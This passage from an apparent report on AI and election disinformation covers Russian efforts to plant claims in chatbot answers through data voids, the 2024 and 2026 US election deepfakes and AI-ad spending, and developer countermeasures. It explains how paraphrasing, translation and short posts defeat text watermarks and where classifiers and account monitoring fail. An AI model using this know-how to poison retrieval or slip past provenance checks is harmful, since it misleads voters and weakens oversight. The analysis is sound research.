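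Another group of researchers doubted the explanation and ran a smaller test in the same year, asking ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 about Kremlin-linked claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated the disinformation. Eight percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, and most of those answers described the source as unverified or disputed. The researchers found little sign of successful manipulation and thought data voids were a more likely reason for the references.

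Drozdiak reports a newer and larger test by the research company CASM Technology, which the British think tank Demos published in July 2026. The company found that Russian actors had chosen to target chatbots over traditional search. In nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, the chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate.

The three rates are hard to compare because each team chose its own false claims and used different models and wording. The rates also don't settle the argument about intent. When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, that shows the site was available to it, but not what the site's owners intended. The lack of readers could also have other explanations. For instance, someone in Moscow may be paying by the article, and the previous section described operators who exaggerated their results to their superiors.

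Researchers could more easily test whether planting works. They could take pairs of equally obscure falsehoods, with only one of each pair copied across the Pravda network, and compare how often chatbots repeat them. If volume alone were enough, chatbots would repeat planted claims even on subjects that newspapers cover thoroughly, whereas if data voids are necessary, planted claims should succeed only where coverage is thin. The Brennan Center's result on familiar election conspiracies fits the data-void explanation, although it did not involve the Pravda network.

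The two accounts are also compatible. Decode39 describes a 2026 NewsGuard test that included the claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft. The claim came from a Russian influence operation, and 11 Pravda sites spread it. Few honest outlets would have a page about a report that does not exist, so the Pravda sites exploited the void by filling it with their 11 copies.

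Storm-1516 seems to have benefited from chatbots by luck rather than by design in the Talarico case. It posted a video on X, had bots promote it and got political accounts to pick it up, as it would have done before chatbots existed. Brandt also says it is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots. Some of its earlier stories left more text online. In October 2025 it claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a ranch in Wyoming for $79 million, and Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* describes a website connected with the story. Such a site may be meant to convince people who look the story up, but a chatbot's search can find it just as easily.

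### How many people asked?

NewsGuard put its own questions to the chatbots, and only the tester saw each wrong answer. These tests are the only evidence for Brandt's argument that chatbots helped the fabrication reach "a much broader audience" than a social media post could, and they don't support it. Only Google and Microsoft know how many other people asked their chatbots about the video and what they were told.

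In a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they searched for information with them. The potential audience is therefore roughly a fifth of adults, or about five million people in Texas. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters ask chatbots about candidates.

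But to encounter this claim, they would have had to ask one particular question within about a day. If one in a thousand of the five million did, 5,000 people got an answer, and not all of those answers were false. To equal the 850,000 views on X, about one in six would have had to ask. AI Overview complicates the estimate because it appears above ordinary search results, so anyone who typed Talarico's name and "accused" into Google might have seen it without choosing to use a chatbot.

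Most people who asked chatbots about the video had presumably heard of it already, so the chatbots probably added little to its reach, but they may have added to its effect. Gemini and Copilot already have users who trust them, unlike the chatbots that researchers configured to give false health answers. If one of the few voters who suspect the video is fake checks with Gemini, an answer that repeats the accusation looks like independent confirmation. The same answer would matter much less to someone who had already made up their mind about Talarico. No study has measured how often any of this happened.

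### Safeguards for voting questions and for rumors

In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms. Richardson wrote on September 9 in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) that Google would highlight official resources in AI Mode, its chatbot within Search, and in AI Overview and the Gemini app. The nonprofit Democracy Works supplies the data, which it gets from election officials. According to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the data includes polling places, early voting sites and drop-off locations. OpenAI announced a similar connection for ChatGPT in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) on October 20, the day the video appeared.

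These measures are sensible against a false polling date, because there is an official record of the true date, but there is no official record of what a candidate has not done. In September, five weeks before Copilot repeated the claim, Microsoft came closer to describing the problem when it acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context" (quoted by Brandt).

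More searching would not have solved the problem either. Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms and reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. A user asking who is on the ballot needs that search, but a search about a rumor that is a few hours old may find only the rumor. A model that didn't search at all would more likely have replied, correctly, that it had no record of any such accusation.

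A company can also have its chatbot decline election questions, as Google did in Gemini and AI Overview before the 2024 election. This blocks planted claims, but it also blocks accurate answers and can embarrass the company. In late October 2026, AI Mode told users that Donald Trump had won in 2016 and 2024 but sent those who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. That difference can falsely suggest that the 2020 result is in doubt, a common claim in election disinformation. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technology gap". *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that the Gemini app named Joe Biden, as did AI Mode when people asked from abroad.

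Brandt makes a narrower proposal, that chatbots should warn users when information on a subject is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do. In Talarico's case, a chatbot might have warned that the accusation came from a new account on X and that no news organization had confirmed it. The software would need to check how old the sources are, whether they are independent of each other, and whether they contain the claim. The last check alone should have caught AI Overview's answer. The warning would also appear on true stories in their first hours, when it would still be accurate.

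The warning has to be in the answer, since few people will follow the links. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a study of seven AI platforms in which 151,872 answers about the midterms came with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each.

Ranking reliable sources higher helps once some have covered a claim. Until then, it only puts the least bad page on top, so a chatbot would also need a minimum standard for treating a page as evidence. Blocking known propaganda sites is worth doing, but the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and Storm-1516 used X, which no search company is likely to block entirely. Giving chatbots access to good journalism may do more. NewsGuard compared three AI voice assistants and found that access to accurate news sources can prevent them from spreading false claims. Amazon's Alexa+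 declined to produce the false audio that ChatGPT and Gemini readily made. Publishers would have to agree to provide this access, and most will want to be paid.

AI companies could also send a correction to each user who received a false answer, which a newspaper can't do for each reader. Google and Microsoft could search the stored histories of signed-in users for conversations in which Gemini or Copilot repeated the accusation, then show those users a correction the next time they open the app. They could publish the number of people affected without naming anyone.

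## The US elections of 2024 and 2026: how much reached voters

James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas two weeks after the false video about him appeared. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. He won despite the fakes, but they may still have lost him votes. Most evidence from recent elections has this weakness. Researchers can count the fakes they find and look up who won, but they can't tell from either how many voters changed their minds.

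### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would change little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked both views against that year's elections. They used every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI to make political content in elections worldwide. They judged whether the makers of each case meant to deceive and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what someone like a video editor or voice actor would have charged for similar content.

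In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. These included parodies, chatbot errors, and a clone of his own voice that a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used to talk to voters. The other 39 were four financial scams with fake videos of politicians and 35 attempts at political deception worldwide. Imitating any of these 39 deceptive cases without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI.

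The News Literacy Project documented false claims about the American election and found that people used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million, but it is unclear whether the call stopped anyone from voting.

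The cost estimates are convincing for a single fake meant for everyone, but less so for tailored disinformation. At $300 per version, 150 versions for 150 audience profiles would cost $45,000. In the study that used that many profiles, 150 articles from GPT-4o cost about 40 cents. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first price is for images, audio or video and the second is for text. Still, AI saves more money with each extra version. The extra versions may not be worth having, though, since tailoring did little to make messages more persuasive in most of the survey experiments.

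The database probably also misses most AI-written text, which is harder to recognize than a synthetic face or voice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the low count could mean that deepfakes were rarer than people feared or that the database missed many of them.

### What the spy agencies found

In September 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cited anonymous sources describing a classified assessment that US spy agencies had completed in 2025. The agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the election, but concluded that Russia, Iran and China had each run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and favored Donald Trump, while China targeted specific races.

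In earlier public assessments, the agencies used "interference" for attacks on the technical side of an election, such as voter registration or ballot counting, and "influence" for attempts to sway voters. If they used the words the same way this time, they found that nobody had tampered with the vote, which leaves open whether the influence campaigns worked. Matishak also reports that, according to those earlier assessments, foreign governments avoided tampering partly because they believed influence campaigns were more effective.

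Before the 2026 midterms, officials told congressional staff that AI tools had drawn a wider variety of actors into influence campaigns, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and groups with fewer resources. They planned two more classified reports before the vote but no public warnings. In 2024 the agencies had issued public statements, sometimes more than once a week. This change makes the two elections harder to compare, because the public may now never learn of a foreign campaign that the government knows about.

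Outside government, Ahmed warned eleven days before the vote that popular chatbots would still make images supporting false election claims.

### $137 million in lawful advertising

Much of the AI content that voters saw in 2026 came from campaigns and political groups that bought advertising openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political ads, published several counts during the year.

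| Date of count | Ads made at least partly with AI | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October total comes from its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives more detail on the ads counted in October, which ran in 34 states. For 2024, the Wesleyan project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads. After the 2026 election, *Political campaigns spent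 $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter and reported that 90 percent of the ads were Republican.

The totals measure what sponsors paid to show these ads, not what anyone spent on AI or on deception. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that an ad counts even if AI only replaced a stock shot of a handshake. The totals are also small next to other campaign spending. In Senate races alone, the two sides spent $463 million on ads in the two weeks to October 11, more than three times the total for AI-made ads in the whole election cycle up to then.

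One case gives a rough idea of how spending divides between making an ad and showing it. A group called The Front Line Action released a video about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, with AI-generated scenes of cards reading "Death to America". The video disclosed its use of AI. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a federal filing that lists $12,187.50 for production and $80,000 for media, both to oppose El-Sayed. The filing doesn't name the ad, but if the money was for this one, showing it cost more than six times as much as making it.

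The true number of AI-assisted ads is certainly higher than 220. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for ads with disclaimers, and watched for AI visuals. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, says in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious deepfakes but miss less obvious uses of AI. His example of an obvious deepfake shows a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. Because the team searched for disclaimers, it was more likely to find ads that had one, so probably fewer than 27 percent of all AI ads have one.

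The count is almost no help in measuring AI-written text, because an ad scripted by a language model looks like any other if real people perform it. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Their uses include drafting scripts and fundraising emails. Campaigns probably sent voters far more AI-written text than AI video.

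Lawful advertising can still mislead. An ad from Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave. If Paxton's campaign wanted viewers to think the speech was real, the ad was disinformation. It was not an influence operation, because voters could see who was behind it and Talarico could answer his opponent directly. The makers of the Russian video, by contrast, used the name of a former pupil to hide their identity.

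The lawful ads almost certainly reached far more people than the Russian video, which had about 1.3 million views. At $40 per thousand showings, a price invented for illustration, $137 million buys about 3.4 billion showings. Even at ten times that price, the ads would have had more than 250 times as many showings as the video had views. The Wesleyan count doesn't measure how many of the ads were deceptive.

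### What observers concluded after the vote

Within weeks of the November 3 election, several news organizations judged that AI had not decided it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) draws its headline conclusion about both the ads and the foreign operations, and NPR's Javaid reached the same conclusion about the ads. After heavy losses in the midterms, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

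The Republican losses don't show that AI ads failed, even though Republicans ran most of them, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Judging ads by who won would make ordinary advertising look useless too. In the Texas race, the Democrat won even though pro-Democratic ads accounted for only 27 percent of ad spending in the two weeks to October 11.

The conclusion is probably still right, because AI-generated footage is unlikely to affect votes much more than other campaigning does. In the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on general-election votes.

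A report from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, as described by EconoTimes, separates deceptive deepfakes from "political slopaganda", AI material that is obviously artificial. It concludes that current evidence doesn't establish whether such material changes election outcomes. Campaigns may find it more useful for raising money or getting supporters to vote than for winning people over. That would fit the petition experiments, in which most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. It would also make donations and turnout better measures of its effect than polls on which candidate people prefer.

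Researchers met at Georgetown University days before the vote. Bode and Groome (2026) write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, their account of the meeting, that fundamental questions remain about how effective the technology is.

### Why a real effect could stay hidden

If disinformation had moved a few thousand votes in 2024 or 2026, it is hard to see how anyone would know.

Suppose a false story persuades 10,000 of the five million voters in a hypothetical state, or 0.2 percent, to switch from the leading candidate to the opponent. The lead shrinks by 20,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would change the winner if the lead had been 15,000 votes, but not if it had been 300,000. To detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points reliably, researchers would have to survey about a million people who had seen the story and another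 million comparable people who had not. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

If a fake had moved one state's voters by several points in the last two weeks of the campaign, polls from before and after would probably have shown a shift, although other events might have caused it. So the lack of a visible effect is reasonable evidence against large effects but almost no evidence against small ones.

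Investigators also see only part of what circulates. They can find public posts and published articles, but not a false polling date forwarded to a family WhatsApp group the night before the vote. To measure a public post's reach, they usually have to rely on its view counter. The platform has better data on who saw the post and where those people live, but not on how they voted.

Comparing independent lists of known cases could give a rough idea of how many are missing. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, kept a list of deepfakes related to the 2024 elections that has 133 entries, and WIRED's has 78. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method works here. To use invented overlaps as examples, 60 shared cases would give an estimated total of 78 × 133 ÷ 60, or about 173, while 20 would give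 about 519. The result would probably be too low, because both lists are likely to include the deepfakes that made the news and miss the ones nobody reported. The German Marshall Fund also started earlier, in September 2023, so entries from the extra months would have to be removed before comparing the lists.

None of this is evidence that hidden effects exist. A claim that disinformation swung a close race needs evidence other than the election result.

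### Damage to trust

Experts told CNA that the real damage may have been deeper divisions and less trust. Travis Ridout, another director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who no longer know what to believe may decide "I'm not going to believe anything", which makes it hard to vote based on facts. He also thinks that false claims can influence people even if they recognize the footage as AI-generated.

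Kapoor and Narayanan doubt most fears about AI and elections, but they take the liar's dividend seriously. This is researchers' term for a politician's ability to dismiss a real but embarrassing recording as AI-generated once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. It would work even if nobody ever saw a deepfake, as long as people had heard enough about them.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far, and much of that evidence measures worry about deepfakes or disapproval of them, rather than lost trust in elections or the news. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters in September 2026, 66 percent were very concerned that deepfakes could change how other people vote, while 33 percent were very concerned about their own vote. Many people evidently think others are easier to fool than they are. In the same survey, 95 percent called it unacceptable for a campaign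 to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

The New York University report also lists harm to trust and more hostility between parties as risks, not as measured effects. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, reported that the election results had heightened tensions within political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. Those tensions followed the results, so they can't be attributed to AI.

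Americans have other reasons to distrust their elections. Matishak writes that Trump has undermined public confidence in them, most recently by saying in a national address in June that they had been left vulnerable to being "rigged and stolen". Documents the White House released revealed no new weaknesses in election systems. To separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of such speeches, researchers would need to ask the same people about their trust several times and know which fakes they had seen in between. Experiments could also help, for example by showing some participants a series of labeled deepfakes and then asking all participants whether they believe a genuine recording.

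### Messages for particular groups

The best-documented figures from these elections don't show whether tailoring mattered. The Wesleyan counts cover sponsors, spending and disclaimers, and the review of 78 deepfakes covers intent and cost. Neither compares a message written for young parents or retired voters with a generic one. The survey experiments and the trial with real advertisements are better evidence on that point, although almost none used disinformation.

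Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them show future ads to "hyper-specific audiences". Such microtargeting does not itself tailor the message, but it may soon give campaigns more reason to write a separate version for each small group.

Lawful campaigns could also test whether tailored ads work without deceiving anyone. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive a tailored ad, a generic ad or none, then compare turnout in the three groups using public voting records. Only a fairly large effect would be detectable, and campaigns that find one may prefer to keep it to themselves.

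## What AI developers can do: refusals, account bans and marked output

In mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan, which OpenAI described in its February 2026 report, had six parts, including negative comments about Takaichi, complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs.

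At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, by then under way. It covered five of the six themes, leaving out only the praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. The posts that OpenAI later found did not seem to come from its models, so the operators had evidently carried out the campaign without them.

The refusal therefore didn't prevent the operation. At most, it made the operators get the work done some other way. That can still delay an operation or lower its quality, and here the delay was about two weeks. The campaign's first hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unnatural Japanese, and a more idiomatic version appeared in November. ChatGPT might have suggested the better version at the start, but that is a guess. The refusal probably doesn't explain why so few people saw the campaign, because platforms quickly removed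 many of its accounts.

OpenAI learned a lot from the user's status reports. One included the hashtag, which was so rare that investigators found the accounts by searching for it. One of these accounts had insulted a Chinese dissident in January 2025, which connected the campaign to earlier harassment. According to another report, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

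If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the refusal, it would have stopped helping with the paperwork but would never have seen the later reports.

### A framework from 2023

Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that operators would switch models. Their paper grew out of a workshop in October 2021 and appeared two months after ChatGPT. They judge each countermeasure by whether it is technically possible, whether those who would have to adopt it are likely to, what harm it might cause, and how much it would reduce the threat.

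Most measures open to developers do badly on the second question. A company that vets its customers strictly loses some of them, including the propagandists, to a company that doesn't. The strict company bears the full cost, and the public benefits little unless its competitors are equally strict. The surest measure would be not to build large language models at all, which the paper considers extremely unlikely.

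Goldstein and colleagues still saw some value in restricting access. As long as the restricted models are clearly better than the free ones, keeping propagandists out denies them some of the savings. But how much a better model helps depends on the task, and a two-sentence political comment doesn't require the best one available.

They also considered training models to stick to the facts. But many influence operations, such as the Iranian columns about the war, rely on claims that are true, slanted or impossible to check. An accurate model could still serve these operations, and might even make their texts more persuasive.

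### Refusals depend on what the user reveals

Developers publish usage policies and train their models to decline requests that break them. In the July 2026 test of state-linked claims, some developers' models complied far less often than others, so this training can work.

Refusal works best when a request reveals its purpose, as the Takaichi plan did with its fake foreign residents. But most of the work in an influence operation looks harmless. In the Fish Food operation, the main user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for a set of comments on it. Three of the comments then appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. A student or a newspaper's social media editor might make the same request. The deception was in how the comments were published, which happened outside ChatGPT.

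### Looking at the whole account

Developers can also monitor accounts over time. Classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited use, flag suspicious activity for human investigators. Goldstein and colleagues suggested reviewing users who make unusually many requests, but noted that this wouldn't catch an operation that needs only a few articles. The Iranian operation published almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or fewer than two a week.

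Investigators can use clues that recipients of the finished text can't see. In a case from February 2026, people used ChatGPT accounts to draft English emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote their requests in the simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China, mostly during business hours there.

Investigating accounts reduces users' privacy, because investigators have to read their conversations. A company that can recognize a police officer from working hours and writing system could also recognize an exile who writes under a pseudonym.

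### Bans and published reports

OpenAI banned the accounts in these cases. A ban interrupts the work, but there is little evidence that it ends an operation. In May 2024 OpenAI linked a website attacking Chinese dissidents to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. More than a year later, the user in the Takaichi case described the same site as the work of a program that was still running.

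Publishing the findings can do more than the ban, because it gives other companies and reporters names, websites and hashtags to look for. OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024, and Anthropic and Google have published their own. But the reports help only if someone uses them. For example, the "Michael Harrison" byline had already come up in March 2026, yet the Iranian operation was still placing columns in September.

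The reports are also selective, because each company sees only what people do with its own models and chooses which of the operations it caught to publish. The public evidence for the refusal in the Takaichi case is OpenAI's own account, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) attributed to the company. It would help if companies also published how long each operation used their models before the ban and how many users they banned by mistake.

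### Checking who the customers are

Identity checks matter most for the developer interface (API), where customers can build their own chatbots. Researchers used an API to build the chatbots that gave false health answers, and OpenAI banned one API customer that was part of the romance scam with the flirtatious chatbot.

OpenAI originally asked API customers what they wanted to build, but by late 2021 it had switched to a faster, more automated sign-up. Huawei apparently planned to offer an early Chinese model only to trusted institutions. Goldstein and colleagues note that companies trying to sell access have a strong incentive to avoid slow reviews.

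An identity check would not reveal what a customer intends to do. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a real technology company, which could have supplied real documents. Identity checks might make bans last longer, since a banned company would need a new legal identity to return. But they could also exclude honest users, such as a human rights group in a country where registering one is dangerous.

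### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often several tokens would fit equally well. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic's watermark slightly influences which tokens the model chooses so that they form a statistical pattern. The watermark adds no hidden characters. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind.

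In a simplified watermarking scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding few words to split the vocabulary into "favored" and "unfavored" halves before the model writes each token. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favored token. The split changes at every step, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens.

About half the tokens in human-written text will happen to be ones the watermark favors. Suppose the share is 65 percent in watermarked text. A 200-token text would then contain about 130 favored tokens instead of 100, a count that fewer than one in 10,000 human texts of that length would reach. A 30-token post would contain about 20 instead of 15, but about one in 20 human posts of that length would reach that count by chance, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone.

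Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because it replaces tokens the software steered with tokens it didn't. If someone rewords the 200-token text and changes 120 of the tokens, about half of the new ones will be favored by chance. The number of favored tokens falls from 130 to about 112, which is no stronger evidence than the 30-token post. The real loss would be greater, because changing a word also changes which tokens count as favored right after it. Translation replaces almost all the tokens. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that editing also weakened OpenAI's watermark in the company's own tests.

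The length problem may matter more than paraphrasing, because operators who write short texts can avoid a watermark without trying to. The EU's code of practice doesn't require one on texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. That exempts most tweets, replies, ads and forwarded rumors. The Iranian columns would have been long enough for the requirement to cover them.

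Goldstein and colleagues thought it might be possible to attribute a large collection of text to a model even if single posts are too short. In the simplified scheme, twenty posts of 30 tokens would together contain about 390 favored tokens instead of the 300 expected without a watermark, which would be overwhelming evidence of one. But the developer would have to watermark short texts voluntarily, and an investigator would first have to suspect that the twenty posts belonged together.

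Even a clear result doesn't identify the operator. Uuk reports that Claude's watermark can't be traced to a person, organization or conversation.

Developers can also mark AI output with provenance records, which are digitally signed notes attached to a file about how it was made. Claude adds them to several types of image file using an open standard called C2PA, according to Search Engine Journal. They don't work for text in a chat window, which has no file to attach them to, and text copied out of a document loses its record. Marking is more useful for images and video, as it was with the fake doctor on Facebook.

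### The duty to mark AI output in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

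Article 50(4) applies to people and organizations that use AI professionally. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that they must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, with special rules for text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. An influence operation is very unlikely to label its own posts. Article 50(2) is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

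The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The details come mainly from a voluntary code of practice, according to the law firm Orrick's overview, *EU AI Act* (2026). Under the code, companies should watermark longer text, and add both a watermark and a signed record to text in files such as PDFs. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other watermarks, companies may for now limit access to their detectors to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission.

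Companies apply the duty differently. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched in the EU since August 2, wherever in the world people use them. OpenAI marks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU, while API customers anywhere can choose to turn the watermark on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Because marking in ChatGPT depends on the writer's location rather than the reader's, an operator in St. Petersburg who used it to write for German voters would probably get unmarked text, while a charity in Germany would get marked text.

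In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and says it is giving researchers access to its detector first. It dropped an earlier watermarking plan in 2024. A company survey had found that almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users would use it less if it marked their text, according to Search Engine Journal. Goldstein and colleagues described this problem, in which the first company to act loses customers. A law that covers every company largely removes this problem, but only where the law applies. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same week as the European rule, doesn't cover text, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out.

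Article 50 also doesn't require a model to refuse anything. A company can comply with it even if its model writes false articles about vaccines, as long as the company marks them as AI-generated. The EU's July regulation goes further on sexual images. It bans systems that foreseeably produce such images of people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards, and it lists refusal training and classifiers as examples of safeguards. A similar rule for disinformation would be much harder to write, because someone would have to decide which political claims are false.

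### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for statistical patterns in ordinary AI-generated text and don't require the developer's cooperation. The ones that Macko tested caught 77 percent of AI-written social media posts but, given the volume of posts on a platform, they would still miss many.

Suppose an influence operation uses AI to write 1,000 of a million posts, and people write the rest themselves. A detector that catches 77 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text (the 1 percent is invented) would flag 770 posts from the operation and 9,990 from ordinary people. About 93 percent of the flagged posts would be false positives. Many ordinary people also use chatbots to write their posts, so even a perfect detector of AI text would flag a lot of posts unconnected to the operation.

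Detectors also need frequent updates, and Goldstein and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improve. Detectors are more useful for examining accounts that investigators already suspect for other reasons.

### What changes with open-weight models

Nearly all these measures depend on the developer running the model, so they fail or weaken when an operator downloads an open-weight one.

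| Measure | What happens when an operator runs its own copy |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Further training can weaken them, and the developer can't update the copy |
| Classifiers and account investigation | The developer doesn't see the requests |
| Bans and identity checks | There is no account to check or close |
| Threat reports | Investigators have only the published posts to work from |
| Watermarks and provenance records | The operator controls whether the software adds them |
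| Detectors that need no watermark | They still work, with the same weaknesses |

Refusals and account bans don't stop people from using other models. Goldstein and colleagues mention a researcher who fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and then had it post more than 30,000 times in three days. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the same province had tried two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If the reports are true, the operators already had a substitute when ChatGPT refused.

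The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies after release, so it has to act beforehand, for instance by testing the model for misuse or releasing it in stages.

The other measures still have some use, however. Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026, when they could have downloaded capable open-weight models for free. They evidently found ChatGPT better or more convenient, so losing access must have hindered them somewhat. OpenAI can also watch them for as long as they use it.

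### What safeguards cost honest users

A health department trying to persuade young parents to vaccinate their children against measles makes requests that resemble a disinformation operator's. It names the audience, describes its worries, and quotes the false claim it wants to rebut. Political campaigners also ask for several versions of the same message. A safeguard that reacts to audience descriptions or well-known falsehoods would hinder health departments and campaigners too.

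The political tests show signs of this problem, as two of the strictest models also failed to produce many posts about harmless facts. The problem might be more or less severe for health workers.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10 out of 10,000 requests for tailored health messages come from disinformation operators. A safeguard that stops nine of those ten and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other requests would turn away about 100 honest users. Some of them, such as a nurse whose hospital has approved only one chatbot, would have no alternative, while the nine operators could switch to another model within minutes. The safeguard would then probably do more harm than good, unless the operators had no good substitute.

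Safeguards would do less damage to legitimate users if they focused on deception. Disinformation operators use invented patients, fake doctors and accounts that pose as local parents, none of which a health department needs. A candidate's campaign can openly argue for its policies to retired voters without pretending to be one of them. When a request contains a false claim, the model can offer accurate text for the same audience instead of just refusing.

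This still leaves claims that are disputed or have recently changed. If official advice on a new disease changes after a developer has trained its model, the model could refuse to write the correct advice. Goldstein and colleagues also warn that training a model to be truthful builds in somebody's view of what is true.

Marking also has a downside for honest users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release written by people could carry an AI mark if they used Claude to tidy or translate it. European law exempts grammar correction from the duty to mark, but not translation. Text that Claude has only proofread may still carry the mark, according to CyberInsider.

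These marks do little harm for now because they are invisible and few people can check for them, but the harm could grow if platforms turned them into visible labels. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. A health department's accurate vaccine leaflet, translated into Somali with Claude, might then lose readers, while a false two-sentence post about the same vaccine would be too short to carry a mark.

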